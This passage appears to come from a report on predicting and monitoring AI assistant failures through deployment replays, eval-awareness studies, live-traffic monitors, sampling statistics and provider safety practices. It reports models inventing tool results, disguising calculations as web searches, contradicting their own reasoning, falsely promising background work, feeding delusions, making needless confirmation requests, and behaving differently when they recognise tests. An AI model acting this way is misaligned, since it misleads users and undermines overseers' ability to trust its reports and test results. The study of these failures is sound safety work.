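One rival forecast came from Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's set of hard cases, which covers nine of the disallowed-content categories. The other assumed that each failure would stay as common as it was with the previous model.

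#### Direction of change

The researchers forecast whether a rate would rise or fall by comparing a replay of the old model with a replay of the new one. Over the three releases, 13 of the rates covered by Challenging Prompts changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts did so for 7.

Three of the hard prompts' six misses concern extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so they could not indicate a direction. Excluding extremism, the replay got 9 of 10 right and the hard prompts got 7 of 10. On the 14 smaller changes, the replay was right 8 times and the hard prompts 9 times, so neither did much better than chance. GPT-5.4 had only four of the larger changes, and the replay got all four right while the hard prompts got two.

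#### Size of the rates

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. For a real rate of 10 per 100,000 turns, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times worse. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some failures are hundreds of times as common as others, so forecasts that get only the rough scale of the real rates right will still correlate well with them.

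A forecast that nothing will change is a harder baseline to beat. The table gives rates per 100,000 turns for four categories in which the replay forecast for GPT-5.4 was more accurate than that baseline and four in which it was not.

| Failure | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
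| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Feeding delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging unhealthy dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning contradicts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay correctly forecast that invented tool results would roughly triple, an increase that no guess based on the old model could have predicted. But it missed the increases in delusions and dependence, the two categories that most directly concern vulnerable users. It forecast rates slightly below the old model's for both, while the real rates rose. Neither category counts towards the 12 of 13, because Challenging Prompts did not cover them.

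For the formal comparison, the researchers used a score that penalises a forecast more the less probable it makes the observed result. With forecast rate *p* and observed rate *q*,

loss = −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)

The replay had a lower loss than the no-change guess in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. The test for a lower average gave p = 0.66. If the two methods had the same expected loss, a result at least this favourable to the replay would occur by chance 66% of the time. The study provides no evidence that the replay was better overall.

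Three categories largely determine that average. The replay does better on invented tool results and worse on contradicted facts by almost the same amount, so its worse result on calculator hacking puts it behind overall. The other 17 categories together make very little difference.

The replay came closer than the no-change guess in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 where it changed less. OpenAI argues, reasonably, that large changes matter most for a release decision, but engineers learn which rates have changed only after the release. Selecting those categories afterwards also favours the replay, because the no-change guess is off by a factor of at least 1.5 in all of them.

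The replay's estimates were better than those from the hard prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The researchers do not count this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the hard-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes. They also corrected a mistyped rate in the no-change comparison, and both corrections made the replay look worse.

### The calculator hacking error

Calculator hacking, in which the assistant does a calculation and presents it as a web search, first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later replayed conversations with that model, and their automated audit found the problem, so an audit before release would have revealed it. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the failure was fairly common.

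The forecast for GPT-5.4 was much less accurate. It predicted that the rate would fall from 11.0 per 100,000 turns with GPT-5.2 to 1.7, but the rate more than tripled to 35.2. Engineers who relied on the forecast would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on openings from its own live conversations. The model and the kind of conversation are the same, so any difference between the rate in this replay and GPT-5.4's real rate must come from the replay set-up or from chance. They then compared GPT-5.4's replies to its own openings with its replies to GPT-5.2's openings to isolate the effect of different conversations.

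The set-up caused most of the largest errors, apparently including this one. With a perfect set-up, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the main problem was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and say they have since fixed it. Tool misuse is especially likely to depend on such details.

OpenAI regards this as good news because engineers can fix problems with a replay more easily than they can predict how people will use a new product. But the comparison covers successive models in one series, which people presumably used in similar ways. Old conversations may be a poor guide to a product with new abilities. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff tried a model trained for long-running tasks, they saw failures that existing pre-release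 tests had missed.

Rates also vary during a single model's deployment, and in the median category they varied more within one deployment than from one model to the next, although updates to the system instructions may explain part of that. Williams and colleagues sampled conversation openings from a long period and now think the most recent conversations might work better.

#### Imitating tools

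Some tools make an exact replay impossible because the web page or file that the old model read may have changed. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI's researchers therefore use another language model to simulate the tools.

They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used Codex, the company's coding agent. The imitating model could see the original session, the code as it stood at the time, and a database of past tool responses, and it had read-only access to network services. A GPT-5.4 model then received a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The same method might help with a consumer assistant's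 searches and bookings, but this test did not cover them.

### Tests that models recognise

Williams and colleagues also measured how much a replay looks like a test to the model. GPT-5.2 produced all the conversations, and a separate copy of it classified each one as real use or a test. Other monitors searched the model's chain of thought for statements that its behaviour was being tested, and for metagaming, or reasoning about how someone will monitor or grade the work.

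| Measure | Real use | Replay | Tests of scheming | SWE-Bench coding test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions a test of behaviour | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.80% | 0% |
| Reasoning includes metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.87% | 29.06% |

The scheming tests present situations that give a model a reason to deceive people or sabotage work. In all six groups of traditional tests, the classifier labelled at least 98.9% of conversations as tests. It relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it mislabelled as tests mostly involved school assignments or users trying out the model's abilities.

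The comparison covered scheming, cheating, coding and exam questions, not the usual tests of harmful advice, so these figures don't mean that an assistant recognises 99% of all safety tests. OpenAI notes that many of its own tests use real traffic and so avoid the problem. A model can also recognise a test when asked without thinking about it unprompted. The classifier labelled every SWE-Bench task as a test, but the model's reasoning during those tasks never mentioned a test of its behaviour.

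A low rate of such statements also does not prove that a model is unaware of the test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost none from most of the open models it examined, and warns that monitoring a model's output will miss any awareness the model does not express there. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that a model may also reasonably suspect a test when it receives a high-stakes task that nobody would yet give it in practice.

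Other developers have also begun to compare tests with live traffic. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the Beam model mentioned being tested about as often in most safety tests as in ordinary use. The exception was jailbreak tests, where it sometimes remarked that the user was attempting a jailbreak. The report suggests that such remarks may help the model resist jailbreaks, so engineers might not want to train them away.

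#### Worse in the test than in real use

The usual worry is that models behave better when they recognise a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reports that earlier studies linked models' spontaneous mentions of a test to more refusals and inflated safety scores. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests AI models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where its reasoning mentioned a possible test and 39% of those where it did not.

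Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found the opposite in a study that OpenAI lists as *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared how six models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings and in similar real cases from Codex. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

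How the models interpreted the test seems to explain part of the gap. Their success rate was 46.1% across all attempts, 61.3% when their reasoning correctly identified a test of respecting warnings, and 22.8% when it mistook the test for one of resisting prompt injection. A model reasoning about prompt injection might well dismiss a genuine warning as a planted instruction.

*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) gives this explanation some outside support. Qwen3-32B, an open model, complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its abilities than when it described a test of its limits. This is a correlation, and the kind of request may have influenced both which test the model described and whether it complied.

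Hsu and Arnesen matched the test cases to real ones only approximately, and the six models were doing coding work, not everyday chat. Still, the results show that engineers can't correct a test score by assuming it is always too favourable. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test kept some value for ranking models.

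### A version for outsiders

People outside a company usually cannot see its private conversations, so OpenAI also tried the replay with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users received free access to older ChatGPT models and agreed to the release of their anonymised chats. For each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the researchers generated new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations.

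Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. If the real failure rate were 10 per 100,000, an error of 2.44 times would give a forecast of about 4 or 24. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models had the lower failure rate, they were right 63.9% of the time. This is better than chance, but not reliable enough to choose between models with similar failure rates.

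*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models. For GPT-5.1, the WildChat replay produced calculator hacking at about its real rate, even though the old conversations contained no examples of it. But in the six categories most closely tied to tools and longer tasks, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. WildChat has few such conversations. About 67% of the sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

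An outside team needs access to the model, enough computing power to generate and grade about 100,000 replies, and a reliable judge. The team usually cannot see the model's full reasoning, which some of the judge's criteria depend on. Without the reasoning, Sheahan and Carroll's average error for misbehaviour rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. Their error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, which makes sense because such uncertainty is hard to detect without the reasoning.

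OpenAI's researchers also ran the WildChat replies through the same safety checks as the live product, an advantage that outsiders may lack. Checking how accurate the public forecast was requires the provider's private data.

Sheahan and Carroll used WildChat to compare models from different companies. They generated replies to 10,000 of its prompts with 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to look for any behaviour it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes conversations. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these models in the same order. Both methods may detect a general tendency towards unsafe behaviour, but they may also both reward ordinary competence, such as following instructions and not inventing facts. GPT-5.4 could also favour other OpenAI models. Repeating the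 grading with o3 barely changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

### Failures too rare to appear

Replay cannot measure very rare failures without an enormous sample. If a failure occurs in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing at least one case in *n* independent conversations is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of 1 million has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.905) of including at least one instance.

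The same formula limits what engineers can conclude from seeing no failures. The chance of seeing none, (1 − *p*)^*n*, is about 5% when *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any failure more common than that would have had more than a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

| Conversations replayed | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10-million failure | Upper limit on the rate if none appears |
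|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% | 30 per million |
| 1 million | 10% | 3 per million |
| 10 million | 63% | 0.3 per million |
| 30 million | 95% | 0.1 per million |

If a replay of *n* conversations produces no failures, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. For 1 million conversations, that limit is 3 per million, or 3,600 failures a week if each of 1.2 billion users received one reply a week. The limit assumes that the judge detects every failure. If it detects only half, the limit doubles to about 6/*n*.

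Estimating how often a failure occurs takes more data than finding a single case. The forecast rate of extremist content from GPT-5.4 was 1.3 per 100,000, which amounts to two or three flagged replies in 200,000 conversations. One more or fewer would change the estimate by more than a third. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

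Finding a new kind of failure takes even more data, since one odd reply may not look like part of a pattern. When Williams and colleagues searched 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations for unlisted misbehaviour, they assumed they would notice any kind that occurred at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. On those assumptions, finding none rules out only kinds more common than about 2.9 per 100,000. Unsafe help with self-harm occurred at 3.7 per 100,000, only slightly above that threshold, so they could have missed an unlisted failure nearly as common.

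The researchers suggest oversampling openings that are more likely to lead to a failure and correcting for this in the estimate. Suppose 1% of openings account for 90% of the cases of a 1-in-10-million failure. Replaying 1 million of those openings would produce about nine cases, whereas a uniform sample of the same size would probably produce none. Multiplying that rate by the openings' 1% share of traffic gives 0.09 per million, close to the true rate of 0.1 per million. But the method requires knowing in advance which openings are risky, and it still can't find a failure that depends on an ability the old model didn't have.

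## Observing live traffic

Some failures first appear in live use, so providers also monitor conversations after release. They look for bad replies, and for users who are in danger or may be planning to hurt someone. In both cases, they are searching for a few conversations among a very large number of ordinary ones.

### From a signal to a new test

Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes a typical fault in ChatGPT. The assistant promised to work on a task in the background, which it could not do, and said when the result would be ready. The user waited for several hours and asked it to hurry before it admitted the truth. A monitoring system could deal with this fault in six steps:

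1. Software collects cheap signals from every conversation, such as classifier scores, thumbs-down clicks and signs of annoyance.
2. It sends a sample, with extra suspicious conversations, to a slower and more accurate grader. A reasoning model reads the whole exchange and notices that the assistant contradicted its earlier promise.
3. People read some of the flagged conversations and decide whether the grader was right.
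4. If the estimated rate of false promises passes a set level, the software alerts an engineer.
5. Engineers repair the fault, perhaps with a new line in the system instructions at first and with more training later.
6. They turn the confirmed cases into a test and run it on every later model.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains how the company handles the first three steps when it looks for violent users. Its detectors include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known forbidden files. Trained staff then review the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the case, act on it or pass it on for closer investigation.

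Slow graders suit the second step because the user isn't waiting for the result. OpenAI recommends reasoning models when label quality matters more than speed.

The sixth step keeps a repaired fault from returning unnoticed. OpenAI paused access to the model trained for long-running tasks after its staff saw unfamiliar failures. It built new tests from those failures and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. Parker Barnes of Google advises engineers to keep a few queries that target the worst possible failures and to run them every time, on both the model and the finished product.

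Engineers can also test a new detector in a shadow deployment, where it checks live conversations but the product ignores its results. This lets them count its flags without refusing any requests. Cunningham and colleagues obtained the 0.05% figure for Anthropic's probe-based system this way.

### What each signal leaves out

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down clicks and comments | Annoying or plainly wrong replies | Harmful replies that please the user, and mistakes the user never discovers |
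| Posts on social media | Strange or shocking replies that people want to share | Embarrassing, private or dull failures |
| Worsening mood during a conversation | Faults that upset people who don't complain | Harm that the user enjoys, or that falls on somebody else |
| Safety classifiers and activation probes | Harms that their training data or written policy covers | New kinds of harm, and harm spread over many innocent-looking messages |
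| Blocklists and hash-matching | Copies of known material | Anything new or reworded |
| Appeals against bans | Some mistaken bans | Violations that nobody flagged, and innocent people who give up |

User ratings can even be higher for potentially harmful exchanges. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Users tended to rate these exchanges higher than others.

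Reading the logs doesn't solve the problem either. Barnes points out on Google's Prodcast that people hold very long conversations and return to a subject in later sessions, so a single log may lack the context needed to understand it.

Sheahan's own method uses reasoning models to search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user is becoming more upset, then judge whether the assistant caused this. The method finds faults that a reader would overlook at the time. For example, the assistant wrote an Excel macro that deleted entire rows when the user may have wanted to clear only certain cells. The code looked reasonable until the user ran it and complained that all the data had gone.

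Detection also depends partly on luck. In another conversation, the assistant polished a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judge flagged the conversation only because the message expressed distress, which it mistook for the user's own.

Sheahan found that conversations with a worsening mood were about twice as likely to violate OpenAI's published rules for its models. Worsening mood is therefore a useful clue, but a poor way to choose which conversations to review if used alone. If mood worsens in 10% of conversations, and those are twice as likely as the rest to contain a violation, a team that read only those would miss 82% of the conversations with violations.

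More capable judges did better at this task. GPT-5 found more of the real problems than o3 or o1, raised fewer false alarms per problem found, and gave severity scores closer to those of human experts. Bad behaviour was more common in the test set than it is in live traffic, so a larger share of the judges' flags will be mistaken in live use. OpenAI also says it does not train its models to improve users' moods. An assistant with that goal could learn to flatter people.

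### Estimating a rare failure rate

The number of flags shows how often a detector fired, but to estimate how common a failure is, engineers can grade a uniform random sample of conversations. Sheahan and Carroll based their live failure rates on roughly 200,000 or more conversations per model.

Even a sample of 200,000 conversations can be too small to measure a rare failure precisely. A failure that occurs in 5 of every 100,000 conversations would appear about ten times in the sample. If engineers find ten cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 2.4 to 9.2 per 100,000. The rate could therefore double from one model to the next without a clear sign in the samples.

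As with replays, engineers can get a more precise estimate for the same amount of work by oversampling suspicious conversations and correcting for the uneven selection:

estimated number of failures = sum, over the failures found, of 1/*q*

where *q* is the probability that the software selected that conversation. A failure with a one-in-five chance of selection counts as five, to make up for similar ones that nobody graded. The method is unbiased, meaning that it gives the right answer on average. Each failure has a probability *q* of adding 1/*q* to the total and otherwise adds nothing, so its average contribution is exactly 1.

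In this invented example, a classifier that needs little compute has marked 1% of a million conversations as suspicious. The engineers don't know the numbers in the second row.

| | Suspicious | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
| True failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Chance of selection | 1 in 5 | 1 in 100 | |
| Conversations graded | 2,000 | 9,900 | 11,900 |
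| Failures found, on average | 18 | 0.1 | 18.1 |
| Weight of each failure | 5 | 100 | |
| Estimated failures, on average | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Without the weights, the engineers would divide 18.1 by 11,900 and report 152 failures per 100,000 conversations, about fifteen times the true rate of 10. With the weights, the estimate has a standard deviation (a measure of its typical error) of about 37 failures. The estimate from a uniform sample of the same size would have a standard deviation of 91, and the sample would contain no failures 30% of the time. To match the precision of the weighted sample, engineers would need to grade about 69,000 uniformly chosen conversations.

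A single estimate can still be well off. About nine times in ten, the engineers will find no failures among the other 9,900 conversations, and the estimate will be close to 90. Most of the other times they will find one, which counts as 100, and the estimate will jump to about 190. Anyone who sees that jump from one week to the next should check how many actual failures it is based on.

The engineers also have to grade some unsuspicious conversations. If they graded only the suspicious ones, their estimate would settle at 90 however many they read, and they couldn't detect the other ten from the data.

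Statisticians call this general technique importance sampling. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, test it on small language models by searching for inputs that make a rare output more likely. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies it instead to rare failures that occur because a model generates its words partly at random. The model may answer the same question safely hundreds of times and then harmfully once. A live log contains only one of those possible answers, so a harmless entry doesn't prove that the question will always get a harmless answer.

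#### LASER

The gain from weighted sampling depends on how well the lightweight classifier separates suspicious conversations from ordinary ones. In LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively), OpenAI uses simple classifiers with reasoning models to find conversations worth grading.

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that similar texts have similar lists. A logistic classifier weights and adds these numbers, as a simple probe does with activations, and converts the sum to a probability. The classifier takes almost no compute to run, but training it requires labelled examples, which the reasoning model can supply.

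"Recursively" suggests that the two take turns. To look for false promises of background work, for instance, the software could proceed as follows:

1. A reasoning model grades a small batch of conversations.
2. A logistic classifier learns from those grades.
3. The classifier scores millions of other conversations.
4. The reasoning model grades a new batch, chosen mainly from the highest scores.
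5. The classifier learns from the larger set of grades, and steps 3 to 5 repeat.

Such a loop can become too narrow, like an attacker model that repeats its best attack. If the first examples all contain a delivery time, the classifier may keep finding delivery times and overlook an assistant that claims to be "still working on it". Adding some randomly chosen conversations to every batch reduces this risk. To estimate a failure rate from the results, engineers also have to record each conversation's chance of selection, which they need to calculate the weights.

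### Grouping conversations without reading them

All these methods look for a fault that somebody can describe. *Clio* (2024) presents Anthropic's system of the same name, which instead starts from the conversations and looks for patterns among them. Claude summarizes each conversation, for example by its topic, and leaves out names and other private details. Software converts the summaries to embeddings and groups similar ones. Claude then gives each group a title and a description, again without private details, and arranges the groups under broader headings.

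Clio shows Anthropic's analysts the groups and their sizes instead of the conversations. It also drops any group with too few users, because a description of three people's conversations might identify them. This makes Clio unsuitable for finding very rare failures. If the assistant encourages a particular delusion in only three people, the group will be too small to appear.

Clio can find a topic that nobody thought to search for, but it still requires trust. The privacy of the result depends on a language model leaving out the right details, and Anthropic's computers have to process every conversation in the sample.

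### What providers have published about their users

OpenAI released its first estimates of distress among ChatGPT users in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, in October 2025.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

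In the two columns on suicide, the figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people.

To produce the estimates, OpenAI worked with mental health specialists to write detailed guides to the signs of each problem and to good and bad replies, then measured its traffic against them. The company warned that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in method can change the numbers considerably. For a problem that appears in 0.01% of messages, a detector that wrongly flagged one harmless message in 10,000 would double the count.

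OpenAI also claimed that an update to GPT-5 had reduced unsatisfactory replies in live traffic by 65% to 80%, depending on the subject. Clinicians who compared replies to difficult prompts found that the updated model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o. The two ranges can both be correct because they are based on different baselines and prompts.

The clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of the replies. If half of the replies were undesirable, people who guessed would agree half the time, so kappa would be only 0.42 to 0.54. Such disagreement alone probably doesn't explain an improvement of 40% or 50%, but it would make much smaller differences between models hard to interpret.

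These estimates can't be meaningfully combined with the failure rates that Williams and colleagues measured, because the figures come from different models, months and definitions. About 10 in 100,000 messages showed signs of psychosis or mania, and GPT-5.4 fed delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs in 5.2 of every 100,000 turns. Dividing the second figure by the first does not show that the assistant replies badly to about half of these messages.

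Anthropic's figures cover related subjects but aren't directly comparable. *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) used Clio and found that 2.9% of Claude conversations were about emotional or personal needs. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%. These are shares of conversations, and most people who ask for relationship advice are not in danger. Anthropic's later study of distorted beliefs and actions comes closer to measuring harm. It found severe cases in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but it assessed potential harm because logs rarely show what the user did next.

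#### The promised safety report

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced a Community Safety Report on violence and other dangers. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, the company has promised a first edition in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, and updates every six months. The reports will include anonymized examples and "relevant data", but OpenAI has not committed to publishing error rates, account bans or referrals by country.

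The one new number was OpenAI's count of more than 200 reports to police or other authorities between July and September. The announcement gave no earlier figure for comparison. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation, puts the usual number at about 15 to 30 a year. If both figures are right, the company now reports people at least 27 times as often. The audience has grown, and OpenAI has changed its detectors and its criteria for reporting, so the increase doesn't mean that users have become more violent.

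No outside researcher appears to have used the underlying conversations to check OpenAI's estimates of distress, its failure rates per 100,000 turns, its count of police reports, or the numbers in either of Anthropic's studies. For an external check, a provider would have to give a few researchers secure access to a sample of its private conversations, or let them run their own labelled examples through its detectors.

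### How quickly engineers can repair a fault

Suppose an assistant writes a billion replies a day and one in every 10,000 is dangerous. That is 100,000 dangerous replies a day, so the assistant will give almost 17,000 more during a repair that takes four hours and 2.1 million more during one that takes three weeks.

Blocking the exact text of a known jailbreak is the quickest and most brittle of the repairs that Felipe Tiengo Ferreira describes on Google's Prodcast. He calls it "super dumb", though it is still useful against an attack that thousands of people are copying from the same post.

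Engineers can also change the system instructions or the written rules of a filter at almost any time. Barnes considers these the first tools any company should have. They catch rewordings that an exact match would miss, but models do not follow every instruction, and attackers can sometimes get past the filter.

The newest of these methods is the narrow training that takes a few hours. Google keeps the details secret, but Ferreira says the model learns to recognise a certain kind of dangerous question or reply and avoid it. Because the model learns the subject instead of a phrase, the fix also works on new wordings.

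A further round of post-training changes behaviour more broadly, but it takes weeks. Computation accounts for only part of that time, because engineers also have to design the training steps and create the data. Releasing a finished model can take from several hours to days.

Providers can combine these methods by blocking the known wording in the morning, training on the subject by the evening and including the cases in the next full round. Each repair can cause a new fault, and Ferreira describes his work as a loop in which fixing one thing makes something else happen. A model that has learned to avoid questions about overdoses might stop telling people with headaches how much ibuprofen to take. After every repair, engineers therefore need to monitor refusals as well as the original fault.

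### What should follow a flag

Providers also have to decide what to do about the user. They can show a crisis line, move the conversation to another model, end it, tell a parent, close the account or call the police. The harm to the user from a wrong decision ranges from almost none for showing a crisis line to a great deal for calling the police.

Suppose 120 of 1.2 billion weekly users are planning an attack. A detector with 90% recall and a 0.01% false positive rate would flag 108 of them, along with about 120,000 innocent people. It would be absurd to call the police on everyone flagged, but showing them all a helpline would do little damage.

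Human reviewers remove most of the false alarms, but to do so they read the private conversations of 120,000 innocent people. If they correctly report all 108 planners and wrongly report one in 1,000 of the innocent people, police will visit 108 planners and 120 innocent people.

#### Responses inside the conversation

When OpenAI's router detects signs of acute distress, it normally chooses a reasoning model. According to OpenAI, if the user has selected a non-reasoning model, the router uses GPT-5 Instant instead to give a helpful answer sooner. Either way, the user can keep talking to an assistant, and nobody else has to learn about the conversation.

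The October 2026 measures go further. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. ChatGPT will also give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. This rule removes the need to guess a user's intentions, but it also withholds the information from historians and crime novelists. ChatGPT could also end a conversation just as someone describes violent thoughts that frighten them.

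#### Telling a parent

Parents with linked accounts cannot read their children's ChatGPT conversations, but they may get a notice if OpenAI's software and reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. The notice contains only the information parents need to keep the child safe. Employees review every flagged case first, and the company aims to notify parents within an hour, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. OpenAI later extended the notices to cover teenagers whose accounts it has closed over violent threats or acts. An outside test found that many alerts failed to arrive, though OpenAI disputes the test's method, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026).

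In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), OpenAI says it puts teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom when these conflict. It estimates each user's age from signals such as behaviour so that it can apply different rules to teenagers, and it treats uncertain cases as under 18. An adult whom the system misjudges can confirm their age through Persona, an outside company, but has to give up some more privacy to do so.

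Vaishnavi J (2025), in *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*, praises OpenAI for being candid about the conflict between safety and privacy, but thinks this framing can obscure designs that protect both. She also asks how accurate age prediction has to be, since some 13-year-olds will pass as adults. Moving more uncertain users into the teenage version catches more children but also restricts more adults.

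#### Calling the police

The dispute is sharpest over whether to report users to the police. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a user who described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed the case, and some wanted to alert the Canadian police. The company suspended the account but did not contact the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. In February 2026, police identified the same person as the suspect in the Tumbler Ridge shootings in British Columbia, which killed eight people.

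Dupré reports in *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post* that the banned user kept using ChatGPT by opening another account. A ban can also leave a provider knowing less than before, because the provider loses the history that made the first account look suspicious. OpenAI says it now tries to find a banned user's other accounts and prevent new ones.

Inside OpenAI, investigators wanted to report far more cases, while the legal team argued for more privacy. OpenAI argues that reporting too readily can traumatize young people and their families through unannounced police visits. Mint describes a Texas teenager who spent hours with ChatGPT role-playing an attack on his school and uploaded a map of the building and photographs of himself with a gun. OpenAI did not report him, and the employees knew of no later violence. The Texas and Tumbler Ridge cases looked similarly alarming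 before anyone knew the outcomes, so Tumbler Ridge alone can't show how many cases OpenAI should report.

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before the company can treat a threat as credible and imminent. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases, and users can appeal against bans. The company says it would report the Tumbler Ridge account today, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, has apologized for not reporting it.

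Looser criteria catch more real threats but also send police to more innocent people. Rijo relates that police in Brazil arrested a farmer after OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which sent it to the country's justice ministry. Prosecutors accuse him of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody and denies guilt. His lawyer complains that investigators received only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Those replies could matter a good deal, since an assistant that plays along with a violent story may draw the user further into it.

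### Why logs rarely reveal a cause

Logs can show that distressed people use an assistant, but not whether the assistant caused their distress. Someone who is already unwell may turn to ChatGPT at three in the morning because nobody else is awake. The conversation may help, do harm or make no difference, and the person's mood in the log will partly reflect events they never mention.

Changes over time are just as hard to explain. If fewer conversations show suicidal planning after a new model comes out, its replies may have helped people. Some troubled users may also have moved to another service, or the new model's replies may include fewer questions, so people reveal less. Engineers may have changed the detector in the same month. They can rule out this last explanation by running the old and new detectors on the same conversations, but checking the others requires information from outside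 the logs.

In OpenAI's first report on teenagers, users took a break or ended the chat within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The company presents this as a sign that its measures work, but many of those chats would have ended within five minutes anyway, and the figure doesn't show how many. OpenAI could find out by withholding the reminder from a random group of users and comparing them with the rest, though it could hardly withhold a suicide helpline in the same way.

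## Staged releases and failures that reached users

Companies also test new versions of an assistant on random groups of users before releasing them to everyone. In a randomised online test, or A/B test, software randomly assigns each user to the current version or the new one and keeps them on it until the test ends. Apart from chance differences, the two groups differ only in the version they received, so engineers can isolate the effect of a new model by comparing them, which they can't do with live logs.

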